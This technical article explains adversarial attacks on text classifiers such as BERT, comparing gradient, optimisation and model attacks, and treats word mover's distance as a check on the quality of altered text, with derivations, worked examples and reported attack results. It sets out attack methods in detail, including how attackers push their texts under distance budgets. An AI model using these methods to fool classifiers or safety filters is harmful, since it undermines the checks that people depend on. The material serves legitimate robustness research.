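# Word mover's distance as a quality constraint on adversarial text, and how attacks minimise it

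## Adversarial texts and the three kinds of attack

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered slightly so that a text classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) gives an example from a collection of film reviews. BERT, a neural language model fine-tuned to classify such reviews by sentiment, correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When "film" is changed to "films", BERT labels the sentence positive, but a reader would still see that it is negative.

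Whether a reader would still give the altered text its original label needs separate checking, because an attack only tests the model. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces influential words with near-synonyms. In one example, it flipped the model's label by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Jin and colleagues then had people label a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time, so up to one altered sentence in twelve may not have been adversarial, although some of the disagreement arises because judges also disagree about untouched sentences. *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2018) contains a clearer failure. It lists as a success a film review whose only change is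 the score at the end, from 4/10 to 7/10, which would probably lead a reader to change the label too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with changes too faint to notice that made a network misclassify them. In one set, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. Text classifiers have the same weakness, and later models still have it. When Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran the TextFooler attack on an undefended BERT, the model's accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences fell from 91.54% to 6.59%. The accuracy of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two successors to BERT, fell to 7.80% and 8.57%.

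### What the attacker has to work with

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural classifier normally computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one. The loss, $L(x, y)$, measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label $y$. It is near zero when $y$ gets almost all the probability and becomes large as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker adjusts the input and leaves the weights unchanged. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the input increases, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

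Neural networks operate on numbers, so each word must first be represented by a vector, called a word embedding. Words used in similar contexts have embeddings that lie close together, so "clothing" is near "shirt" and far from "dish". Gong and colleagues used a set of embeddings called GloVe, with about 2.2 million entries in 300 dimensions.

Attackers differ in how much of this machinery they can access. With white-box access, the attacker has the network and can compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send in texts and read the outputs, usually the probabilities. Hard-label access is more restrictive, since the attacker sees only the final label. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a still more restrictive setting, in which the attacker cannot query the victim and has to craft texts against stand-in models, hoping that they transfer.

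An attack's access to the model makes a large practical difference. TextFooler, which uses the model's probabilities, cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0% to 6.6%, with an average of 827 queries per review. *PivotAttack* (2026), a paper on the hard-label setting, compared six attacks on BERT, also with Yelp reviews, but allowed only 100 queries per review. The best of the six succeeded 9.7% of the time, though the lower query limit explains some of that gap.

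### Why text is harder than images

Belinkov and Glass, in the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), name two problems that text poses and images do not.

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), noise of size 0.007 per pixel, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, changed an image network's answer. But there is no English word one hundredth of the way from "film" to "soundtrack". An attacker can add noise to the embedding of "film", but the result will almost never be the embedding of any word. The attacker then has to round it to the embedding of a real word, usually the nearest. If the noise was small, the nearest word is probably "film" again, and the text is unchanged. If it was large, the new word may mean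 something else.

The other problem is that there is no agreed measure of how much a text has changed. For images, researchers use norms of the pixel differences: $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, explain why these norms work poorly for text. Counting changed words treats a synonym and an antonym alike, and the largest single change is hard to compute when the new word is missing from the embedding dictionary. Morris and colleagues give an example that illustrates the first point, though they use it for another purpose. Turning Shakespeare's "summer's day" into a "winter's day" changes one word, and so does turning "film" into "films".

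Wang and colleagues list the substitutes that researchers had tried by 2019. Two, Euclidean and cosine distance, compare vectors. Jaccard similarity is the share of words that two texts have in common, and edit distance is the smallest number of edits that turn one string into the other. The last is word mover's distance (WMD), the least total distance that the embedded words of one text must travel to become the words of the other.

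Morris and colleagues doubt that a single number could measure whether an altered text is close enough to the original, since two different texts are never indistinguishable in the way two images can be. They split the requirement into four: the altered text should keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original character by character, and not look tampered with. An attacker may need only some of these, and a text can easily meet one but fail another. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but anyone who knows the sonnet would suspect that the line had been altered.

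### Two ways to state the problem

Suppose, though, that some distance $d(x, x')$ between an original text and an altered one is on hand. Researchers then pose the attack in one of two ways. The first asks for the closest input that the classifier labels differently:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Szegedy and colleagues posed it like this for images, with the extra demand that the new label be a particular one, $l$. The constraint is awkward, because a label flips all at once and gives a search nothing to follow. So they moved it into the objective and minimised a sum,

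$$c \cdot d(x, x') + L(x', l),$$

where the loss now measures how far the network is from answering $l$. A large $c$ keeps the search near the original, and a small $c$ lets it wander until the label changes. As Carlini and Wagner describe the method in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the attacker tries different values of $c$ to find the one that yields the nearest adversarial example. For neural networks the answer is only approximate, because the loss surface is not convex and the search can settle in a merely local minimum.

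The second form fixes a budget $\epsilon$ and asks how much damage fits inside it:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \leq \epsilon.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues solved an approximate version of this in one step. Let $\eta$ be the noise, and let no pixel move by more than $\epsilon$. For small noise the loss rises by about $\sum_i \eta_i \, \partial L / \partial x_i$, and the way to make that sum as large as possible is to push every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

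$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

The loss then rises by roughly $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial L / \partial x_i|$. The sum has one term per pixel, so the rise can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why invisible noise changes the answer.

The two forms are closely related but have different objectives. If the nearest mislabelled input lies at distance $d^*$, there is a mislabelled input within the budget exactly when the budget is at least $d^*$. With two labels and the usual logarithmic loss, the label flips once the loss passes $\log 2$, about 0.69. The first form stops there, while the second keeps raising the loss as far as the budget allows.

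Attacks on text often have a weaker goal than either of these. Jin and colleagues accept any text that changes the label and has a similarity of at least $\epsilon$ to the original. Liu and colleagues accept any text that changes the label and is at a distance of at most $\epsilon$ from the original. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical paper, also uses the bounded form, but with no label to change. Its attacker looks for the paraphrase that moves a target embedding model's output furthest while a second model still places it within a set radius of the original.

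An attack's success rate depends heavily on who sets its budget. Morris and colleagues asked people which altered sentences kept their meaning, tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match the answers, and added a grammar checker. With these changes, the attack's success rate against BERT on film reviews dropped from 86.6% to 10.6%.

### Gradient, optimisation and model attacks

Gong and colleagues sort attacks into three kinds, using a scheme they derived from work on images. In their formulas, $x^*$ is the adversarial input and $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm of the kind described above.

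A gradient attack perturbs the input along the gradient of the target model's loss. Its generic step is

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L) \quad \text{or} \quad x^* = x + \epsilon \, \nabla_x L,$$

and the aim is usually to raise the loss as far as a given amount of noise allows. It needs white-box access, and it is fast. The category also takes in DeepFool, which uses gradients to step repeatedly towards the nearest point where the label changes. DeepFool is thus after the smallest distance, so the three kinds do not line up neatly with the two forms of the problem. What separates them is how the attacker searches.

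An optimisation attack searches directly for the closest input that changes the model's answer:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \|x^* - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x), \;\; x^* \text{ a valid input}.$$

Gong and colleagues say these attacks add subtler noise and usually have a higher success rate. They also call them "usually black-box", but their leading example, the method of Szegedy and colleagues, uses a gradient-based routine, L-BFGS, to minimise an expression that contains the network's loss. GAversary, the attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), is black-box. It is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's output scores and uses GloVe to find similar words. It cut accuracy further than two other attacks, BAE and A2T, but changed about twice as many words. Its objective includes no penalty for replacing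 words, and the paper lists adding one as future work.

A model attack trains a second model, $g$, to turn inputs into adversarial ones, so that $x^* = g(x)$. The original is the adversarial transformation network of Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. Gong and colleagues give its objective as

$$\min_g \; \beta \, \|g(x) - x\|_p + \|f(g(x)) - f(x)\|_{p'},$$

where $f$ now stands for the classifier's full list of output probabilities and $\beta$ weighs closeness of input against closeness of output. Taken literally, this cannot be right: a $g$ that copies its input makes both terms zero and fools nobody. The missing piece is the target class. Baluja and Fischer train $g$ to disturb the classifier's outputs as little as possible while making a chosen wrong class $t$ come out on top, so the second term should read $\|f(g(x)) - r_t(f(x))\|_{p'}$, with $r_t(f(x))$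 the original outputs rearranged to put $t$ first.

Training $g$ takes work, but each new adversarial input then requires only one pass through a network. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), a recent attack on text, takes the same approach, using reinforcement learning. An attacker model replaces words or word fragments at random positions and receives a reward that depends on the target's confidence in the true label before and after the change. A second term rewards similarity to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns sentences into vectors. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the trade-off between the two terms.

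### Score, filter or objective

These attacks can use a distance as a score, a filter or a term in the objective. A score is computed after the attack is over, as Gong and colleagues did with WMD. It doesn't affect which texts the attack finds, and it may not distinguish one attack from another (in the *PivotAttack* comparison, all six attacks scored between 99.3 and 99.5 out of 100 for similarity, while the share of words they changed ranged from 1% to 3.4%). A filter rejects any candidate replacement whose distance is too large and treats the rest equally. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) filters paraphrases by WMD, and the software library *TextAttack* (2020) includes a maximum embedding distance among the constraints a user can attach to an attack. When the distance is a term in the objective, like the similarity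 reward in *RL-ATTACK*, the search tries to reduce it. A small distance is then weaker evidence of quality, because the attack may find texts that have a small distance but that a reader would not accept. Gong and colleagues, who had used WMD as a score, suggested in their closing paragraph that optimisation and model attacks could minimise it.

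## How word mover's distance is defined and computed

Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) introduced WMD in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* to compare documents that have similar content but different vocabulary. For example, they compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with a sentence in which Obama speaks to the media in Illinois. The two sentences share only words like "the" and "in", so a measure that counts shared words puts them as far apart as any two unrelated sentences. But the embedding of "Illinois" is close to that of "Chicago", and the embedding of "media" is close to that of "press". Using embeddings from the neural method word2vec, trained on about 100 billion words of news, Kusner and colleagues found a WMD of 1.07 between the two sentences, compared with 1.63 between the Chicago sentence and "The band gave a concert in Japan".

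### The linear programme

Give each distinct word $i$ in a text a weight $d_i$, equal to the number of times it occurs divided by the length of the text. The weights add up to 1. Write $d'_j$ for the weights in the other text. Moving one unit of weight from word $i$ to word $j$ costs the straight-line distance between their embeddings:

$$c(i,j) = \|x_i - x_j\|_2.$$

A transport plan is a table $T$ whose entry $T_{ij}$ says how much of word $i$'s weight goes to word $j$. WMD is the cost of the cheapest valid plan:

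$$\min_{T \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(i,j)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = d_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = d'_j \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The constraints on the left require each word of one text to send out exactly its own weight, and those on the right require each word of the other text to receive exactly its own weight. A word may split its weight among several others, and must do so when the two texts differ in length.

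The objective and constraints are linear in $T$, so this is a linear programme and a solver can find its true minimum, although the search for an adversarial text has no such guarantee. WMD is a special case of the earth mover's distance, which researchers in computer vision had already used to compare images. Because $c$ is a metric, WMD is a metric on lists of word weights, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Two different texts can have the same list, and the WMD between them is then zero.

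Kusner and colleagues tested WMD by using it to classify documents by their nearest neighbours. It had the lowest error on six of eight collections, and on average its error was 0.42 times that of plain word counts, though Sato and colleagues later re-evaluated WMD and disputed the size of the advantage. Most of these collections sort documents by topic or source. An adversarial text and its original share their topic and nearly all their words, so success at this task is only indirect evidence that WMD works for small edits.

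### A worked example

This example uses invented two-dimensional embeddings for seven words: *the* (0,0), *was* (2,0), *film* (4,0), *movie* (4,1), *good* (2,4), *great* (4,4) and *not* (2,2). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

Each word in "the film was good" has weight 1/4. To turn the sentence into "the movie was great", leave "the" and "was" in place, move "film" a distance of 1 to "movie", and move "good" a distance of 2 to "great". The cost is

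$$\frac{0 + 1 + 0 + 2}{4} = 0.75.$$

No plan is cheaper, because every word has already gone to the nearest word available in the new sentence.

The word mover's distance between a text and a reordering of its words is 0. "Was the film good" has the same word weights as "the film was good", so no weight needs to move. The same is true of "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Now insert "not", to get "the film was not good". There are five words, so each needs a weight of 1/5. The four old words have 1/4 each, and every one of them has $1/4 - 1/5 = 1/20$ to spare. All of it goes to "not", which lies $\sqrt{8}$ from "the", $\sqrt{8}$ from "film", 2 from "was" and 2 from "good":

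$$\frac{\sqrt{8} + \sqrt{8} + 2 + 2}{20} \approx 0.48.$$

With these coordinates, reversing the verdict on the film gives a smaller word mover's distance than paraphrasing it. The coordinates are made up, but the effect of text length is general. Inserting a new word into a text of $n$ words produces a distance equal to the average distance from that word to the old ones, divided by $n+1$. Inserting "not" into a 200-word review therefore adds very little distance.

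The distance also depends on how the text is preprocessed. Kusner and colleagues first remove stop words, common words such as "the" and "was" that say little about the topic. That leaves "film good" and "movie great", with a weight of 1/2 on each word, and the distance doubles to 1.5. Stop lists often include "not", and inserting it then does not change the distance. Kusner and colleagues also drop any word that has no embedding, so replacing a word with a misspelling that has no embedding has the same effect as deleting it. WMD scores from two papers may therefore be on quite different scales.

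### When every word stays in its place

Many attacks replace words one for one, which keeps the length the same. WMD then has a simple upper bound. Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be the embeddings of the original words in order, and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of the altered text. Identity matching sends the weight $1/n$ at each position to the same position in the altered text. Every position sends out what it has and receives what it needs, so this is a valid plan, and the cheapest plan cannot cost more:

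$$\text{WMD} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|u_i - v_i\|.$$

Unchanged words contribute nothing to the sum. If the attack changes $k$ words and moves them an average distance of $\bar\delta$, the bound is $(k/n)\,\bar\delta$, or the change rate multiplied by the average move. An attacker can therefore get a low WMD by changing few words, choosing close replacements, or picking a long text.

The bound can be very loose. When "the film was good" becomes "was the film good", the words in matching positions are 2, 4, 2 and 0 apart, for a mean of 2, although the true distance is 0. In *Approximating High-Dimensional Earth Mover's Distance as Fast as Closest Pair*, Beretta, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) define the earth mover's distance between sets of equal size as the cost of the cheapest one-to-one pairing, adding up the distances instead of averaging them. Identity matching is only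 one of the $n!$ ways to pair up the words of two $n$-word texts.

There is a condition under which it is the best one. Let $\delta$ be the largest displacement $\|u_i - v_i\|$, and suppose that any two distinct words of the original lie at least $2\delta$ apart. Take the altered word at position $j$ and any original word $u_i$ that differs from $u_j$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|u_i - v_j\| \;\ge\; \|u_i - u_j\| - \|u_j - v_j\| \;\ge\; 2\delta - \delta \;=\; \delta \;\ge\; \|u_j - v_j\|.$$

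So no word of the original is closer to $v_j$ than $u_j$ is. Every valid plan must move a weight of $1/n$ to position $j$, and each unit of that weight travels at least $\|u_j - v_j\|$. Summed over all positions, the weighted distance under any plan is at least that under identity matching, so WMD equals the mean displacement. This also holds when words repeat, because two copies of a word are at the same distance from $v_j$.

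In the plane example, changing only "film" to "movie" gives $\delta = 1$. The closest words in the original are 2 apart, so the condition holds with equality and the distance is 1/4. Changing "good" to "great" as well raises $\delta$ to 2, and the condition fails because the closest words would have to be 4 apart. Identity matching is still optimal there, which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

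Werner and Laber (2019), in *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants*, plotted the word2vec distances between all the words in a collection of Reuters news, and most were around 1.2 to 1.4. If all the words of a text were that far apart, displacements of up to 0.6 would meet the condition. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.6 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.82, which is a strict standard for a synonym. A text may also contain related words that are closer together, such as "film" and "movie", and then even 0.6 is too much.

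Small noise on the embeddings is a more favourable case. Backurs, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Nearest Neighbor Search for Optimal Transport*, analyse a model in which random points on a high-dimensional sphere each move by a small amount. A moved point is about $\sqrt{2}$ from every original point except its own, so the optimal plan matches each point to its original with high probability.

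### Two cheaper lower bounds

Kusner and colleagues derive two quantities that never exceed WMD and take less work to compute.

The centroid distance is the distance between the weighted average embeddings of the two texts. To see that it is a lower bound, take the optimal plan $T$ and use the fact that the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths:

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\|x_i - x_j\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(x_i - x_j)\Big\| \;=\; \Big\|\sum_i d_i x_i - \sum_j d'_j x_j\Big\|.$$

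The last step uses both sets of constraints to replace the sums over $T$ with the weights. The centroid distance doesn't capture movement that cancels out. If one word moves left and another moves right by the same amount, the average doesn't change.

Relaxed WMD comes from dropping one of the two sets of constraints. Every plan that was valid before is still valid, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. Without the constraints on what each word receives, the best plan is easy to find, since each word sends all its weight to the nearest word in the other text, however much piles up there. Dropping the other set gives the same calculation in reverse. Both results are lower bounds, and relaxed WMD is the larger of them:

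$$\max\left\{\sum_i d_i \min_j c(i,j), \;\; \sum_j d'_j \min_i c(i,j)\right\}.$$

The proof about identity matching above used the right-hand sum. In the classification tests of Kusner and colleagues, each sum on its own did worse than the centroid distance, but the larger of the two had an average error 0.45 times that of word counts, close to the 0.42 of exact WMD. This maximum, relaxed WMD, was also a tight bound, averaging 96% of the exact distance, compared with 30% for the centroid distance.

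Those figures come from comparing separate documents. The opposite can hold when a text is compared with a slightly altered copy, as the next table shows for four alterations of "the film was good".

| Altered text | Mean distance by position | WMD | Relaxed WMD | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the movie was great | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| was the film good | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
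| the film was not good | (lengths differ) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| the great was good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, an attack has replaced "film" with "great", 4 units away, and the result is nonsense. Relaxed WMD halves the distance because it lets "film" send its weight to "was", which is only 2 units away but already has its full weight. This is a bad error for a quality check because it favours replacements that are far from the original word. The centroid distance equals WMD here, as it does whenever an attack replaces a single word. The average then moves by $\|u - v\|/n$, which is also the upper bound from identity matching, so WMD must equal it.

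Atasu and Mittelholzer (2018), in *Low-Complexity Data-Parallel Earth Mover's Distance Approximations*, identified shared words as the general weakness of relaxed WMD. If two texts contain the same distinct words in different proportions, the relaxed distance is 0 because each word is matched to itself in the other text. They demonstrated the problem with images of handwritten digits, treating each pixel as a word with a position in the plane. When they included the black background, all images had the same set of pixels, and the share of nearest neighbours with the right digit fell from 97.5% to 11%, which is close to chance.

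Their remedy is to cap the weight a word can send to any one destination at that destination's own weight. This gives a series of tighter bounds, all between relaxed WMD and the exact distance. The cap does not help with "the great was good", though, because "film" and "was" both have a weight of 1/4, so "film" can still send all its weight to "was".

A preprocessing step that Werner and Laber describe works better on this example. It first cancels the weight that the two texts share and removes words with nothing left to receive from the list of destinations. The triangle inequality makes this safe. Suppose a plan moves weight from "film" to "was" and an equal weight from "was" to "great". The direct distance from "film" to "great" is no longer than those two distances combined, so some optimal plan leaves all the shared weight where it is. After cancelling, "film" can only go to "great",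 and the relaxed distance is 1, the exact value. For the inserted "not", the four old words have 1/20 left each and can send it only to "not", so the relaxed distance rises from 0.40 to the exact 0.48.

### What it costs to compute

Kusner and colleagues give $O(p^3 \log p)$ as the best average running time for the exact problem, where $p$ is the number of distinct words. Papers that use WMD still quote this figure, for example *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (2025). Computing the distances between all pairs of words, which the solver also needs, adds $O(p^2 m)$ for embeddings with $m$ dimensions (Atasu, Parnell and colleagues, *Linear-Complexity Relaxed Word Mover's Distance with GPU Acceleration*, 2017).

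Measured times fit the cubic growth. Backurs and colleagues timed the exact comparison of one text with a whole collection. It took 4.23 seconds (0.4 milliseconds per pair) for 10,000 Amazon reviews with about 57 distinct words each, and 41.5 seconds (3.7 milliseconds per pair) for 11,314 newsgroup posts with about 116 each. With about twice as many distinct words, each comparison took nearly nine times as long.

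Most work on speed concerns searching large collections, where there are many pairs of documents to compare. Kusner and colleagues found a document's nearest neighbours by sorting the collection by centroid distance, computing exact WMD for the first few candidates, and then skipping any document whose relaxed WMD was larger than the best distances found. The search still returns the exact nearest neighbours, and it was typically two to five times faster.

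Larger gains came from approximating the distance. Atasu and colleagues noticed that a search repeats the same nearest-word calculations, so they computed the distance from each vocabulary word to the nearest query word only once. Each relaxed distance then needs only a lookup and a weighted sum. With this method, one graphics processor computed a million relaxed distances in about 120 milliseconds. On newsgroup posts, the tighter bound that Atasu and Mittelholzer recommend was about 20,000 times faster than WMD with similar search accuracy, but it ran on a graphics processor while WMD ran on an eight-core CPU.

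Werner and Laber stored distances only between each word and its closest neighbours, and gave all other pairs the same large value. Classifying a set of newsgroup posts on a single CPU core took 6,244 minutes (more than four days) with exact WMD, 842 with relaxed WMD, 68 with the lookup method and 13.4 with theirs. Average error over eight collections was similar, at 20.3% for exact WMD and 19.8% for their method. But their method assigns the same distance to every unrelated replacement, so an attack could not use it to rank bad replacements by how bad they are.

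Other researchers changed the calculation to make it faster. *A New Parallel Algorithm for Sinkhorn Word-Movers Distance* (Tithi and Petrini, 2021) uses Sinkhorn smoothing, which reduces the running time to about $p^2$, and its parallel code ran 42 times faster than a C++ baseline. *Binary Encoded Word Mover's Distance* (Johnson, 2022) compresses each embedding to 512 bits. When used to judge which two of three Wikipedia articles belonged together, the compressed version took 1.68 seconds instead of 23.18, with an error rate of 39.3% against 38.9% for WMD.

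In theory, the exact problem can also be solved in less than $p^3 \log p$ time. Beretta and colleagues cite a minimum-cost flow algorithm that runs in time almost linear in the number of edges, which is $p^2$ for two texts with $p$ distinct words each. They also give an approximation within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ that takes slightly less than quadratic time. Whether an exact algorithm could be clearly faster than $p^2$ is an open question again. *Conditional Hardness of Earth Mover Distance* (2019) showed that such an algorithm would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which holds that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large set takes roughly quadratic time. The main reason to believe the conjecture was that it follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about the difficulty of logic problems. That hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, as *Exhaustive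 Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts.

An attacker needs much less computation than a search engine. At the speeds that Backurs and colleagues measured, computing exact WMD for the 827 queries that TextFooler averaged per Yelp review would take about a third of a second with 57 distinct words per text, and three seconds with 116. Cancelling the weight that the two texts share reduces the computation further. If an attack replaces 10 words, at most 10 words in each text have any weight left, so the linear programme has at most 100 variables, however long the review is. If an attack adds noise to every embedding, no weight cancels. But if the noise is small enough to meet the identity-matching condition, WMD is the average length of the noise vectors, and there is no linear programme to solve.

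## Gradient attacks scored by word mover's distance

Gong and colleagues wanted to apply gradient attacks that already worked on images to text, changing them as little as possible. Their attack modifies the embeddings, where small steps are possible, and then converts the result back into words. They use WMD only to score the finished text.

Gong (2018), in *On the Machine Illusion*, the slides for a doctoral proposal, gives the procedure as a few lines of pseudocode. With the test and the scoring added, it goes like this:

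1. Embed the text. The program splits it into words and looks up the vector for each. "Wait for the video" becomes a table with four rows, and with GloVe each row holds 300 numbers.
2. Perturb the vectors. A gradient attack treats the table as if it were an image and adds noise to it.
3. Round. For each perturbed row, the program searches the whole GloVe vocabulary for the nearest entry, which is slow, and writes down that word.
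4. Query the model. The attack has succeeded if the classifier gives the new text a different label.
5. Compute the WMD between the original text and the new one.

The attack computes its noise once, before rounding determines which words change. It does not try again based on the classifier's output or the WMD. The attack only replaces words, so the text keeps its length and, by the identity-matching bound, the WMD is at most the change rate times the average distance between the changed words and their replacements.

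According to Gong, the method assumes that embeddings preserve the relations in meaning between words and that the words that matter most to the classifier get the most noise.

### The update rules

Write $z_i$ for the embedding of the word at position $i$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The two versions of the gradient step then become

$$z_i^* = z_i + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \quad \text{or} \quad z_i^* = z_i + \epsilon \, g_i.$$

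The first is the fast gradient sign method. The second is the fast gradient value method, which keeps the size of the gradient as well as its direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that for logistic regression, a linear classifier, the sign method finds the most damaging noise possible when no input number may move by more than $\epsilon$. That limit makes sense for images, because viewers can't see a small enough change in any pixel, but a single coordinate of a word embedding means nothing to a reader. Since the sign method moves all 300 coordinates by $\epsilon$, every word moves the same distance, $\epsilon\sqrt{300}$, or about 6.9 when $\epsilon$ is 0.40. Influential words therefore get no more noise than trivial ones, contrary to Gong's second assumption. The only words that don't move are those whose gradient is exactly zero. This can happen often in convolutional classifiers,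 because many of them keep only the strongest response of each pattern detector and ignore words that contributed to none of those responses.

The value method does put more noise on influential words, but it has trouble with confident classifiers. Take two labels, and let $s$ be the classifier's score for the correct one, so that its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

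$$g_i = -(1-p)\,\nabla_{z_i} s.$$

The noise is a hundredth of $\epsilon \nabla_{z_i} s$ at $p = 0.99$ and a ten-thousandth at $p = 0.9999$. Texts move less when the classifier's confidence is higher, so $\epsilon$ has to be very large to affect the high-confidence cases at all.

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard designed for images, heads for the nearest point where the label changes. Let $z$ be the whole table of embeddings strung together into one long vector, and let $F(z)$ be a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other. For a small step $r$, the score changes to about $F(z) + \nabla F(z) \cdot r$. The shortest step that brings this to zero is

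$$r = -\frac{F(z)}{\|\nabla F(z)\|^2}\,\nabla F(z).$$

A neural network isn't linear, so one step rarely lands exactly on the boundary. DeepFool repeats the calculation from each new point until the label changes, and adds the steps up to a total $\hat r$. When there are more than two labels, it uses the difference between the current label's score and each rival's as $F$, and steps towards whichever boundary is nearest. The final input is

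$$z^* = z + (1+\lambda)\,\hat r,$$

where the overshoot $\lambda$ pushes the point clear of the boundary. For images an overshoot of a few per cent is enough, but Gong and colleagues had to use a very large one.

The reason lies in the rounding. A perturbed vector $z_i + \eta_i$ turns into a new word with embedding $v$ only if it is closer to $v$ than to $z_i$. Expanding the squared distances gives the condition

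$$\eta_i \cdot (v - z_i) \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|v - z_i\|^2.$$

To change a word, the noise has to move its vector more than halfway to the new word, measured along the line between them. DeepFool looks for the least noise that changes the label and spreads it over the whole text. If the total noise has length 1 and is spread evenly over 200 words, each vector moves $1/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.07. If the nearest other word is 4 units away in the direction of the noise, the vector must move more than 2 units, which is over 28 times as far. With an ordinary overshoot, every vector would round back to its original word, leaving the text unchanged.

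A large overshoot gets around this but loses the property that made DeepFool attractive. The sum $\hat r$ approximates the shortest route to the boundary, but 28 times $\hat r$ is only a long step in a direction that was good near the start. The WMD of the finished text doesn't depend directly on the length of the noise anyway. In this example, a word that changes moves 4 units because the next word in the embedding space is 4 units away.

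### Accuracy before and after rounding

Gong and colleagues tested the attacks on IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on Reuters-2 and Reuters-5, which contain newswire stories in two and five categories. The target classifier was a convolutional network that took GloVe vectors as input and scanned the text for short patterns of words. For each setting, the paper reports accuracy under attack on the perturbed vectors and on the text after rounding.

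The classifier's accuracy on the IMDB reviews was 0.8787 without an attack. Before rounding, the sign method reduced accuracy to 0.1213 at every noise setting. After rounding, accuracy was 0.1334 with $\epsilon$ at 0.40 but 0.6770 with $\epsilon$ at 0.25.

The accuracy of 0.1213 is exactly $1 - 0.8787$, so the attack seems to have reversed every prediction, including the wrong ones, which became right. That would happen if the attack moved each text away from the classifier's own prediction. An attack that started from the true label would have left the existing mistakes alone, and accuracy could have fallen to zero. The same pattern appears on Reuters-2, where accuracy fell from 0.9854 to 0.0146. Even the weakest noise was therefore enough to flip the classifier's answer on all the two-label texts, as long as the classifier read the vectors directly.

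Rounding then undid much of this. If it affected right and wrong predictions alike, 98% of the flips on IMDB survived at $\epsilon = 0.40$ and only 27% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. Such a steep change is plausible because a vector that stops just short of the halfway point rounds back to its old word, however much it had disturbed the classifier. Noise of 0.25 per coordinate moves each word by 4.3 units, and noise of 0.40 by 6.9. The accuracy before rounding is thus a poor measure of the classifier's vulnerability, since no one can submit a text made of vectors that don't correspond to words.

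More noise also moves more words past the halfway point, so the setting that fools the classifier most often should also change the most words, and its texts will tend to have a higher WMD. An accuracy of 0.1334 and a text with one changed word are both impressive, but they may come from different settings.

The condition also helps to explain some strange replacements, such as "TahitiNut" for "cliché" in one of the film reviews. The gradient points in whatever direction raises the loss, and a sensible substitute need not lie there. The vocabulary has millions of entries, many of them rare strings, so the nearest word to a vector that has moved several units may well be one that few readers have seen.

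### How far each changed word travels

The paper prints nine adversarial texts, each with its WMD and change rate. When an attack replaces a single word, dividing the WMD by the change rate gives the distance between the old word and the new one, provided both figures count the same words. If the attack replaces several words, the result is their average distance, which may be too low if matching each word to the one in its position doesn't give the smallest total distance.

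Gong's slides show three examples of this kind.

| Collection | A change in the text | WMD | Change rate | WMD divided by change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | "cliché" to "TahitiNut" | 0.0317 | 0.0050 | 6.3 |
| Reuters-5 | "MLN" (million) to "ARL" | 0.0556 | 0.0077 | 7.2 |
| Reuters-2 | "special dividend" to "offers shares" | 0.0817 | 0.0125 | 6.5 |

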